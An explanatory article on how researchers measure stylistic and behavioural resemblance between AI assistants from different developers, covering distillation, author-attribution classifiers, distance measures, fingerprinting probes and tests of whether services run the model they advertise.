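# Measuring how closely AI assistants from different developers resemble each other in style and behavior

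## What does it mean to say that two assistants resemble each other?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba offer others. Although competing companies build these assistants, their answers often sound alike. Two assistants may use the same stock phrases or examples, and occasionally one calls itself by the name of a competitor's product. Researchers have begun to measure this resemblance. Their results depend heavily on what they choose to count, so it helps to know how an assistant is made and at which points two of them could be alike.

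### How an assistant is made

An assistant is built on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it in two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum conversations. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in the manner it began. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how to get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by writing the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", stopping where the Assistant's reply should begin, and letting the model complete the text.

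The second phase, post-training, turns this rudimentary assistant into a product. Developers train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also score the model's own answers and strengthen the tendencies behind the good ones. An assistant model is a language model that has gone through this phase and answers users in a consistent helpful role. Marks and colleagues compare the result to a character in a story that the model keeps writing. They think the base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects one and refines it. They are unsure how complete this account is, but we can use the word "character" without accepting all of it, to mean the organized pattern of dispositions (manner, choices, values) that an assistant shows across many conversations.

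Any particular answer also depends on the system prompt and on chance. The system prompt is text that the company running the service can place before the user's first message, with instructions about role or tone. Even a short one matters. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to everyday questions, and the rate of correct identification fell by 9 to 16 percentage points when the line "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." preceded the questions. Chance plays a role because the model computes a probability for every candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely candidates are drawn. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so comparing two assistants means comparing two distributions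 of answers.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models share a network design (the Transformer), the task of predicting the next word, and much of their training text, including Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. We should therefore expect some resemblance between assistants from different developers, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Resemblance that arises without such training is called convergence.

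The other route to resemblance is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). According to LawAI, a research group on law and AI, the term originally meant that the student learned the teacher's probabilities over all possible outputs, rather than only the correct answers used in ordinary training. Today it also covers collecting a strong model's answers to a set of prompts and using the pairs as training examples. The method is not improper in itself, and leading developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. A trait is inherited if the student has it because it trained on the outputs of a teacher that had it. Resemblance is unsurprising within a model family, meaning one developer's models that share a name and much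 of their training, but it needs an explanation when it appears between families.

### Why the question arises

Developers ask whether two assistants resemble each other because they suspect copying. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of illicit distillation in February 2026, and OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

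Users judge resemblance through familiarity. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) starts from a LinkedIn post that strings together dozens of phrases such as "Fair hit" and "load-bearing". Loi expects many readers to find the post "so Claude", and compares this judgment to hearing an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour. An expert imitator could have played the solo, but the style would be just as real. If the comparison holds, more than one model could have the same character, and a model could lose its character and take on another. This interests philosophers because it separates what an assistant is like from which thing it is. Loi concedes that nobody has yet shown that people can recognize Claude's manner in blinded tests with the famous phrases removed.

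### Four layers of resemblance

Two assistants resemble each other most visibly when they share habits of wording and formatting. Sun and colleagues studied models from 2024 and found that ChatGPT tended to open with "certainly" and to set key points in bold under headings, while Claude more often referred back to the prompt with "according to the text" and used plain lists. Such habits may change over time. The phrases Loi found typical of Claude in 2026 are quite different from those Sun and colleagues extracted, though Loi's LinkedIn post and their statistical analysis are hardly comparable evidence.

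A one-word answer leaves almost no room for style, so it isolates the choice among equally good answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, eight times each. Ninety-five percent of the answers were "oak", though any of hundreds of familiar trees would have done. When the instruction was "Pick a word", 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". Some models have consistent defaults of their own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times when asked for a cheese, where the usual answer is "cheddar", and "mango" all eight times when asked for a fruit.

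Assistants can also resemble each other in how they behave, including what they refuse, how readily they hedge, and whether they check before acting or ask the user a question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, give the example of an assistant that has to cancel a flight booking using an airline's software tools. Every model that succeeds must call the cancellation tool, but only some also look up the reservation to double-check it. Yang and colleagues count the optional look-up and disregard the cancellation, because the task requires it of every successful model. For the same reason, the census asks for a tree and not for the capital of France, since two assistants that both answer "Paris" are alike only in being correct.

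The last layer is the name a model gives when a user asks what it is. Unlike wording, choice and conduct, this name is a claim that can be false. Parikh tested a commercial service advertised as giving access to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model behind it identified itself as Google's Gemma 4, and Parikh confirmed this from its other answers and the billing records, so the model's answer was correct and the service's label was wrong. Often the model's answer is wrong instead, and *STEMMA* (2026) reports that models that misstate their maker mostly name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

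Similarity in one respect, such as phrasing, is a poor guide to similarity in another, such as tool use. Yang and colleagues measured how closely models matched a reference model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in phrasing and, separately, in tool use. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.49, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

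We can ask how similar two models are, whether anyone can tell them apart, which model produced a given text, and whether one of them trained on the other's outputs. A simple example shows that answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Suppose that assistants A and B receive the same hundred one-word questions and give identical answers to ninety-nine of them. Asked to name a smell, A always answers "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) and B always answers "lavender". By a count of shared answers they are 99 percent alike. Someone who sees a single answer, to a question drawn at random, can barely do better than a coin toss at guessing which assistant gave it:

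0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505

Someone who sees all hundred answers can always identify the assistant, and so can someone who knows to ask about smells. The habit does not have to be completely regular. Suppose A answers "petrichor" four times in five and B one time in five, and both otherwise answer "lavender". Someone who sees one answer about smells can then identify the assistant 80 percent of the time, and someone who goes by the majority of five such answers from the same assistant can do so about 94 percent of the time. More evidence makes the two assistants easier to tell apart without making them any less similar.

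The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern. Parikh found that models agree strongly on everyday questions and that a model can be identified by its repeated departures from the consensus, such as answering "petrichor" where others answer "lavender." A set of responses distinctive enough to identify a model or its descendants is called a fingerprint.

Services that can be told apart don't necessarily run different models, because several companies may host the same openly available model, each with its own settings. Among 96 such services, Parikh found 22 whose answers differed measurably from those of other services claiming to host the same model. Yet 18 of these 22 came closer to the model they claimed to offer than to any of the 93 other models on file. One source of difference was whether the host let the model reason step by step before answering.

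Attribution, or naming the model behind a text, is complicated by the need for a list of candidates. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to guess the source of a text, on the outputs of several models but not xAI's Grok. When they gave it Grok's answers, it assigned 82.8 percent of them to ChatGPT. A classifier trained on just Grok and ChatGPT could tell the two apart with 97.7 percent accuracy. The first classifier chose ChatGPT as the closest match among its options, which didn't include Grok. Human judges face a similar problem. Loi argues that "this is so Claude" does not mean "Claude produced this", because people can parody Claude, other models can imitate it, and Claude itself can be told to write differently.

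Resemblance between two models does not establish that one learned from the other. It also cannot show which came first, because if A resembles B, then B resembles A. Among the 94 models that Parikh profiled, Palmyra X5, sold by the company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's nearest neighbours. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, so it is natural to suspect that it was derived from Qwen3. Parikh concludes only that the two answer alike, which seems right, since they could instead have a common ancestor or similar training data. Shared oddities are also weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra has the same steady preference for "mango" as Claude Fable 5, but some coincidences of this sort are bound to occur among 105 models answering 96 questions. With eight samples per question, Parikh found no pair of models whose affinity stood out statistically.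 Anthropic based its accusation instead on network addresses and account records, which bear directly on whether one model learned from another.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

One-word answers are easy to compare because they either match or don't. For longer texts, researchers often use text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a specially trained model computes from a text, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The smaller of the two current models described in OpenAI's programming guide *Vector embeddings* produces 1,536 numbers by default, whether the text is a sentence or a page. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers look at how similar two whole lists are.

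One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the lower part multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows that point in the same direction score 1 whatever their lengths, arrows at right angles score 0, and arrows that point in opposite directions score −1.

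The measure is convenient, but it doesn't separate the layers. In a pilot for the census, Parikh compared free-form answers by their embeddings, and Baidu's ernie-4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier in content. On inspection, the distance came from the model's wordiness and formatting. When limited to one-word answers, ernie-4.5 was in the more conformist half of the field. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) measured this weakness. For the typical prompt, a pair of answers that shared an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that did not about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

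There is no agreed score at which two texts count as the same. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined nine pieces of software that compare a cosine similarity with a fixed cut-off, and the cut-offs ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. A cosine of 0.8 between two assistants' answers therefore means little without the null baseline, which is the similarity we would expect to measure if the effect under study were absent. Answers to the same question already share a topic, so the baseline can be high even if the assistants' characters are not alike.

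## Can a classifier tell which assistant wrote a text?

Cosine similarity gives every number in an embedding the same weight, including those that have nothing to do with which assistant wrote the text. A classifier can learn which numbers help identify the assistant. Sun and colleagues used classifiers to measure how distinctive models are. They reasoned that if two models' answers to the same prompts followed the same distribution, no classifier could do better than guessing.

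### From prompts to a score

Sun and colleagues studied five assistants in use in early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each the same prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of mostly synthetic dialogues, and gathered 11,000 answers per model, 10,000 for training the classifier and 1,000 for testing it. To build the classifier, they added a final layer with one output per assistant to LLM2vec, an existing embedding model. They then fine-tuned it on the labelled training answers, using at most the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each.

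The classifier identified which of the five assistants wrote a held-out answer 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. When it chose between only two assistants, accuracy ranged from 97.2 percent for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek. Even with BERT, an embedding model from 2018, accuracy on all five was 91.1 percent. The source of the prompts also made little difference. For four smaller open models, a classifier trained on answers to UltraChat prompts was still 89.9 percent accurate on answers to prompts from LmsysChat, a collection of real users' conversations.

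To check whether the classifier was responding to sampling settings rather than to the models, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to separate answers that a single Llama model had given under different sampling methods. The best reached 59.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The four open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) also came in two versions. Accuracy was 96.3 percent for the versions trained to follow instructions and 87.3 percent for the base models, with guessing at 25 percent. By itself, this gap is weak evidence that post-training gives a model much of its individual style, partly because most of the pairwise differences were small. Accuracy on the base models was less than two points lower for five of the six pairs, but for Llama and Qwen it was 81.7 percent instead of 97.8. The two versions also produced their texts under different conditions.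 The base models continued web pages, with some randomness in the choice of words, while the instruction-tuned models answered UltraChat prompts and always took the most probable token.

Sun and colleagues got clearer evidence by doing some post-training themselves. They found that example answers can nearly erase the difference between two base models or create one between identical copies. When they fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart dropped from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. They then trained one copy of the Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier separated the copies with 98.9 percent accuracy.

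### What the classifier picks up

To find out where the signal lies, Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. These are the results for the five chat assistants:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
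| The same letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1 |
| First token only | about 50 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| Chinese translation by another model | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1 |

Word order matters little. A much simpler program, which only uses how often single words and pairs of words occur, was right 85.5 percent of the time. The assistants differ even in how often they use the most common English words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the others did. The first token and the formatting also help identify the assistant, because of habits such as ChatGPT's "certainly" and its bold type, but neither is essential. When the four open models were told to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 91.4 percent.

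The results for rewritten texts are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini produced the paraphrases, translations and summaries, so they should all contain some of its wording. Because accuracy stayed above 90 percent for paraphrases and translations, Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning plays a larger role than the exact choice of words. That seems too strong. Shuffling the words of a text removes most of its meaning, yet accuracy on shuffled texts was still 88.9 percent, so the cues overlap, and a classifier that loses one can use another. A paraphrase may also keep the original's length, examples and order of points. A summary drops much of this, and accuracy fell furthest for summaries.

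Each classifier was also trained on the same kind of text it was tested on. A classifier trained on paraphrases can learn whatever survives paraphrasing, but a detector in ordinary use doesn't get this training. *T5-CSBoost* (Kulatilleke, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that many detectors of AI-written text lose considerable accuracy after light paraphrasing or the substitution of a few words. The two findings are compatible because the signal can survive in a paraphrase even if a particular detector fails to pick it up.

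### Newer models, and newer versions of the same model

The models in the original study are now old, but the method still works on their successors. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, applied it to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two older open models from Mistral and Meta. They asked the models for news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews of 90 to 220 words, in continuous prose without headings or lists. The classifier was 99.56 percent accurate, which shows that short passages without formatting are enough to identify the model. The result does not show that assistants have become more distinctive since early 2025, because Ko and colleagues used about three times as many training texts per model and tested a different set of models.

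Their harder tests better show how stable a style is. They applied the classifier, without retraining it, to patents and forum questions, and changed the system prompt so that each model wrote as a patent specialist or a forum member. Accuracy was still 95.04 percent. When they kept the original kinds of text but replaced each model with later versions from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5 for Opus 4.6, accuracy fell to 71.98 percent. With both changes, it was 65.27 percent.

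Part of this loss comes from the method. Ko and colleagues built an alternative called ATLAS, which adapts a language model separately to each family's texts and then checks which adaptation best predicts a new text. It reached 84.30 percent on later versions and 74.27 percent when the kind of text changed as well. This is a clear improvement, but ATLAS still assigned about one in six texts by later versions to the wrong family, since later versions only partly share the style of the earlier ones it was trained on.

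### When the author is not on the list

Like the one that mistook Grok's answers for ChatGPT's, all these classifiers are closed-set, meaning they can only assign a text to an author from a fixed list. An open-set method can also return "none of these".

In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers with different designs on different samples of text from four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. Their ensemble names a family only if all three classifiers choose it, and otherwise names none. On 200,000 test texts from these families, the classifiers disagreed on 1.06 percent, and when they agreed they were almost always right.

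Agreement among all three classifiers is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Their individual error rates were about 1.6, 0.6 and 2.4 percent. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong on fewer than one of the 200,000 texts, but they agreed on the wrong family 234 times. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are partly correlated.

Bitton and colleagues then tested the ensemble on texts from four models that were not in its training data. The three classifiers disagreed on 99.3 percent of the texts from Microsoft's Phi-4, 65 percent of those from Mistral's Mixtral, and all of those from Grok-1. (xAI released Grok-1 as a base model, which may be part of the reason.) But all three assigned 74.2 percent of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. Bitton and colleagues infer that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's models are strongly similar in style, and say that this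 raises questions about the cause. Elsewhere in the paper they say that hidden similarities may indicate distillation, but they do not claim to have shown it for DeepSeek.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest caution, because a text's closest match can depend on which models the classifier was trained on. As they had done with Grok, they left other models out of training one at a time. When they left out Phi-4, the classifier, which had to choose one of the models it knew, assigned most of Phi-4's texts to ChatGPT or DeepSeek, whereas the ensemble had found almost no match for Phi-4. When they left out DeepSeek and included Phi-4, the classifier assigned 76.0 percent of DeepSeek's texts to Phi-4 rather than ChatGPT. The two studies used different DeepSeek models, so their results do not contradict each other. But if Bitton and colleagues had included Phi-4 in training, they might have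 found DeepSeek "closest to Phi-4" instead of "closest to OpenAI".

A classifier can also label a text "unknown" when its confidence in an attribution falls below a set threshold. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Wrote the Book?* on books written by ten models, averaging 49,000 words each. They held out one model at a time and scored the results by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, accounts for both missed and false attributions, and weights every model equally. With plenty of training data, four established methods scored 0.94 to 0.96 on familiar models, but only 0.28 to 0.49 on unseen models, where the correct answer was "unknown". Some methods often confused an unseen model with a related one, such as GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1.

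More training data does not necessarily help. In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in six languages. When trained on more books, one neural classifier got better at recognizing familiar models but worse at rejecting unfamiliar ones in Italian, Chinese and English. Greco and colleagues suggest it may have become overconfident.

A classifier can also work without a list of candidate models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed a text to a current assistant and asked which model had written it, without offering candidates or doing any special training. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35.1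 percent of those from the other eight. It rarely identified the exact version, and did so only once among 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Other assistants did worse, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the right developer for only 58.8 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Even without the list, an assistant that doesn't recognize a style may still guess a famous name. Desai and colleagues tried to separate such guesses from real resemblance by having the assistants list the features behind each answer. For Claude's texts, the assistants tended to cite dry wit, quiet endings and dashes with spaces around them. When they attributed open models' texts to Claude, they cited few of these traits for most of these models, which suggests guessing. But the three most accurate assistants attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude,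 and also noted the same dry wit. An assistant's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but Desai and colleagues found the same shift towards Claude using statistical measures of style, which do not depend on those reasons.

Results for an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, depended on which answers the classifier could give. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, and let it reject texts that matched none of the three. It attributed 85.2 percent of K2.6's texts to Claude and rejected almost none, though it rejected most texts from two unrelated models, Falcon3 and Granite. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 could name any developer, and it correctly named Moonshot for 77 percent of the K2.6 texts. The two studies used different texts, but their results are compatible, because a model can be closer to Claude than to GPT or Gemini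 and still have a recognizable style of its own.

### Why accuracy is not a distance

If a classifier can separate two assistants 97 percent of the time, it is natural to think that they must be very different. This doesn't follow, and a little probability theory shows why. The relevant quantity is the total variation distance, TV for short. Take any set of texts, for example all those that contain the word "certainly", and compare the probabilities that each model produces a text in the set. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set yields. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if the models never produce the same text. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two models produce the text x, then

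TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Now suppose that a fair coin decides which model writes, and that we see one text. The best strategy is to name the model that was more likely to write it, and we will then be right with probability ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Added up over all texts, the averages come to 1 and the half-gaps come to TV, so

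best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) proves this standard result for text generators. An actual classifier may do worse than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance, as *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) explains. Ignoring sampling error, the pairwise accuracies of 97.2 and 99.9 percent that Sun and colleagues found imply distances of at least 0.944 and 0.998.

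An invented example shows how accuracy and distance come apart. Suppose that two models differ only in their use of one word, which appears in 30 percent of the first model's texts and 5 percent of the second's. The distance is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the best accuracy for a single text is 62.5 percent. We achieve it by naming the first model if the word is there and the second if it is not:

½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.625

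Suppose we next get twenty independent texts, all from the same model. The best rule is then to name the first model if the word appears in at least three of them. This is right about 96.5 percent of the time when the first model wrote the texts and about 92.5 percent when the second did, so accuracy is about 94 percent. The formula also holds for whole batches of texts, which is how *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) applies it, and the distance between batches of twenty is about 0.89. The models themselves are no less alike than before, as with the repeated answers about smells. A long answer can have the same effect as many short ones, which may be why accuracy in the study by Sun and colleagues rose with excerpt length and levelled off at about 256 tokens.

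The example also depends on the coin being fair. If the second model wrote nine out of ten texts in circulation, a text with the telltale word would still be more likely to come from the second model, since 0.9 × 0.05 is more than 0.1 × 0.30. Researchers usually test classifiers on equal numbers of texts from each model, so the published accuracies may not hold where one assistant is far more popular than the others.

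Total variation distance is a poor guide to resemblance in the everyday sense, because it counts any two different texts as equally different, however similar they are. If two assistants always wrote the same sentences, each containing a quotation, but one used curly quotation marks and the other straight ones, the distance between them would be 1. A classifier could tell them apart every time, though few readers would notice any difference.

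Measuring how far apart two assistants are requires comparing their texts and knowing how much a single assistant's answers vary. Sun and colleagues did this with ROUGE-1, a score for shared words that equals 1 when two texts use exactly the same words. Two answers to the same prompt scored 0.499 on average if they came from different chat assistants and 0.660 if they came from the same one. By this measure, answers from different assistants shared about three quarters as much vocabulary as repeated answers from one assistant, even though a classifier could tell the five assistants apart almost perfectly.

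Total variation distance can also be estimated without a classifier, but the number of queries this takes depends on the kind of access one has to the models. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how many queries are sufficient. For answers of 200 tokens, with up to 100 possibilities for each next token and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formulas give about 20,000 queries if the models' exact probabilities are available and about 400 million if one can only draw samples, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Price and colleagues also measured the distance between two copies of one model that ran on different serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Such programs can produce noticeably different distributions from identical weights, so the distance between two copies of the same model is not always zero.

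## How do short probes identify a model?

A tester who can question a model directly needs very little text to identify it, because the tester can choose questions on which models tend to differ, while a classifier has to work with whatever text it receives. When Desai and colleagues asked assistants to name the author of a story or an article, the assistants almost never named the exact version. Parikh picked the exact model out of 94 candidates 92.5 percent of the time, using forty one-word answers. The comparison is not quite fair, since Parikh had sampled every candidate beforehand, but it shows how much well-chosen questions help.

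### One question, asked many times

The simplest probe is a single question repeated many times. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models to name a random number between 1 and 100, up to thirty times each. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. A single 42 could have come from either Qwen3-Max or GPT-4o, but GPT-4o would be very unlikely to answer 42 thirty times in a row.

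Bruckner compares two such distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two models answer x, and m(x) is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/m(x)) + ½ Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/m(x))

For a model that always answers 42 and another that answers 42 and 37 equally often, this comes to about 0.31.

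The full test has ten tasks, including a random word, a favourite colour and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner measured distance as the average divergence over all forty combinations of task and language. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The two ranges overlap somewhat, so any cut-off produces errors. At the cut-off where false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, both rates are 7.3 percent. This error rate rises to 10.6 percent with eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, and to 23.3 percent with one combination.

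Parikh's method needs fewer answers because it doesn't estimate a distance at all. It asks how probable the observed answers are under each model's record. If a model gave the answer a to question c in n of its N recorded samples, that answer contributes

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V)]

to the model's score, where V is the number of different answers on file for the question, plus one. The 0.1 keeps an answer that a model has never given from ruling it out completely. Suppose that a service answers "petrichor" when asked for a smell. A model that gave this answer in all six recorded samples is then favoured over one that never gave it by a factor of 6.1/0.1, or 61. If the service answers "oak" when asked for a tree, hardly any candidate gains on the others, because nearly all models give that answer. With forty answers to forty questions, this score identified the model 92 percent of the time,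 compared with 65 percent for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is hard to estimate from one answer per question.

### Choosing the questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for questions that different models answer differently but the same model answers similarly whatever its system prompt and sampling settings. They started with about fifty candidates and kept the eight that worked best together. Useful types included "Who created you?", requests that models refuse, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?" and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network, trained on answers collected under many system prompts, then identified 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy.

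A model's answer about its maker helps identify the model even if the answer is false, as long as the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, called itself GPT-4, while Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so the false claim helped tell the two apart.

Parikh describes two newer methods, both from 2026, that use even less meaningful material. IRIS prompts models for random digits, coin flips and strings of bits, and identified 45 models with 90 percent accuracy from 16 requests. FLIPS, which uses random binary sequences, reached 96 percent accuracy on 237 candidates, and 90 percent when the model might not be on the list. FLIPS treats the same model with a different system prompt as a separate candidate, whereas LLMmap is designed to identify the model regardless of its system prompt. Whether two fingerprints should match therefore depends partly on what the tester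 wants to identify. A provider who knows the questions could prepare for them, so a large and changing pool of ordinary questions is safer than a short published list.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Sometimes the tester has no list of candidates and only wants to know whether a service runs the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical test. They collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and ask whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

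MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two independent answers from model A to the same prompt, and b and b′ are two from model B. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two texts are, and E is the average over all the answers the models might give. The first two terms measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar model A's answers are to model B's.

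An example shows why the self-agreement matters. Let k be 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, and suppose that A and B both answer "lavender" half the time and "petrichor" half the time. Their answers match only half the time, but so do two answers from the same model, and the discrepancy is zero:

0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0

Now suppose that B always answers "lavender". The two models' answers still match half the time, but B always agrees with itself:

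0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5

Looking only at agreement between the models, we could not distinguish the first case, where they have the same distribution of answers, from the second, where they don't.

An exact-match kernel is of little use for long answers because a model rarely writes the same passage twice. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. To test whether a discrepancy between two sets of answers is too large to be chance, one can pool the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

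Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves by storing the weights with less precision or adding a statistical watermark to the text. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

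Such a test can be too sensitive. It often detected a Llama model that Gao and colleagues had briefly fine-tuned on a thousand examples of code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. It can also reject an honest service that adds its own instructions before the user's message. Parikh cites a result from *AgentProv* (2026) in which this happened 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a 2025 successor, the rank-based uniformity test. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the successor checks where the service's answer ranks among many answers from a trusted copy. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *AgentProv* itself applies the MMD to the software tools a model chooses, using an exact-match kernel, which works well there because there are few options.

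*DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the MMD to identify a model from a list, and proves that small samples make models look further apart than they are. For example, the true MMD² between two copies of the model that alternates between "lavender" and "petrichor" is zero. With four answers from each copy, the expected estimate is 0.25 if the calculation includes comparing each answer with itself. With forty answers from each, it is 0.025.

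Hu and colleagues collected four answers to each of 20 prompts and compared them with records of 115 models, without giving the method the temperatures used to generate the answers. The nearest record belonged to the right model 81.3 percent of the time, and a classifier trained on the same records reached 89.9 percent. They recorded each model at several settings because, in a preliminary experiment, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint slightly more than the average change from switching to another model in the same family.

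### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company may fine-tune an openly available model and sell it under a new name. The new model won't answer exactly as its parent does, so checking for identical answers would miss the connection. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether the two models agree more often than unrelated models do. They give both models random beginnings of text and count how often the most probable next token is the same. They then compare the new model with a set of control models in the same way to get a null baseline. They infer descent only if the suspected parent agrees with the new model significantly more often than every control does.

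As an invented example, suppose the new model agrees with the suspected parent on 45 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. The gap is nearly four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the new model agrees more with the suspected parent than with the control. With 300 prompts, the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the inferred parents were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for today's leading assistants. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of relationships found from 56 to 77 percent but lowered the share of correct verdicts from 95 to 92 percent. The additional prompts make smaller similarities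 statistically significant, and some of these come from similar training data rather than descent. The controls matter even more than the number of prompts. With only four control models chosen at random from that collection, fewer than 10 percent of the verdicts were correct.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, use the mathematics of population genetics to draw family trees of models. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of the gene, and calculate the similarity

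S = Σ P₁(x) P₂(x) / √(Σ P₁(x)² · Σ P₂(x)²)

where P₁(x) and P₂(x) are the probabilities that the two models continue a prompt with x, and each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. These are the same quantities as in the MMD with an exact-match kernel. The numerator measures how often the two models agree with each other, and the denominator how often each agrees with itself. From this similarity, Yax and colleagues correctly reconstructed the known relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B.

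When extended to 111 open and 45 closed models, the method grouped most families into clusters but mixed OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models together. These models come from different developers, each of which had trained on its own version of Common Crawl. A short distance on the tree can therefore mean shared training data instead of shared ancestry. Chat services also add their own text around the prompt, so two models may not be completing the same text.

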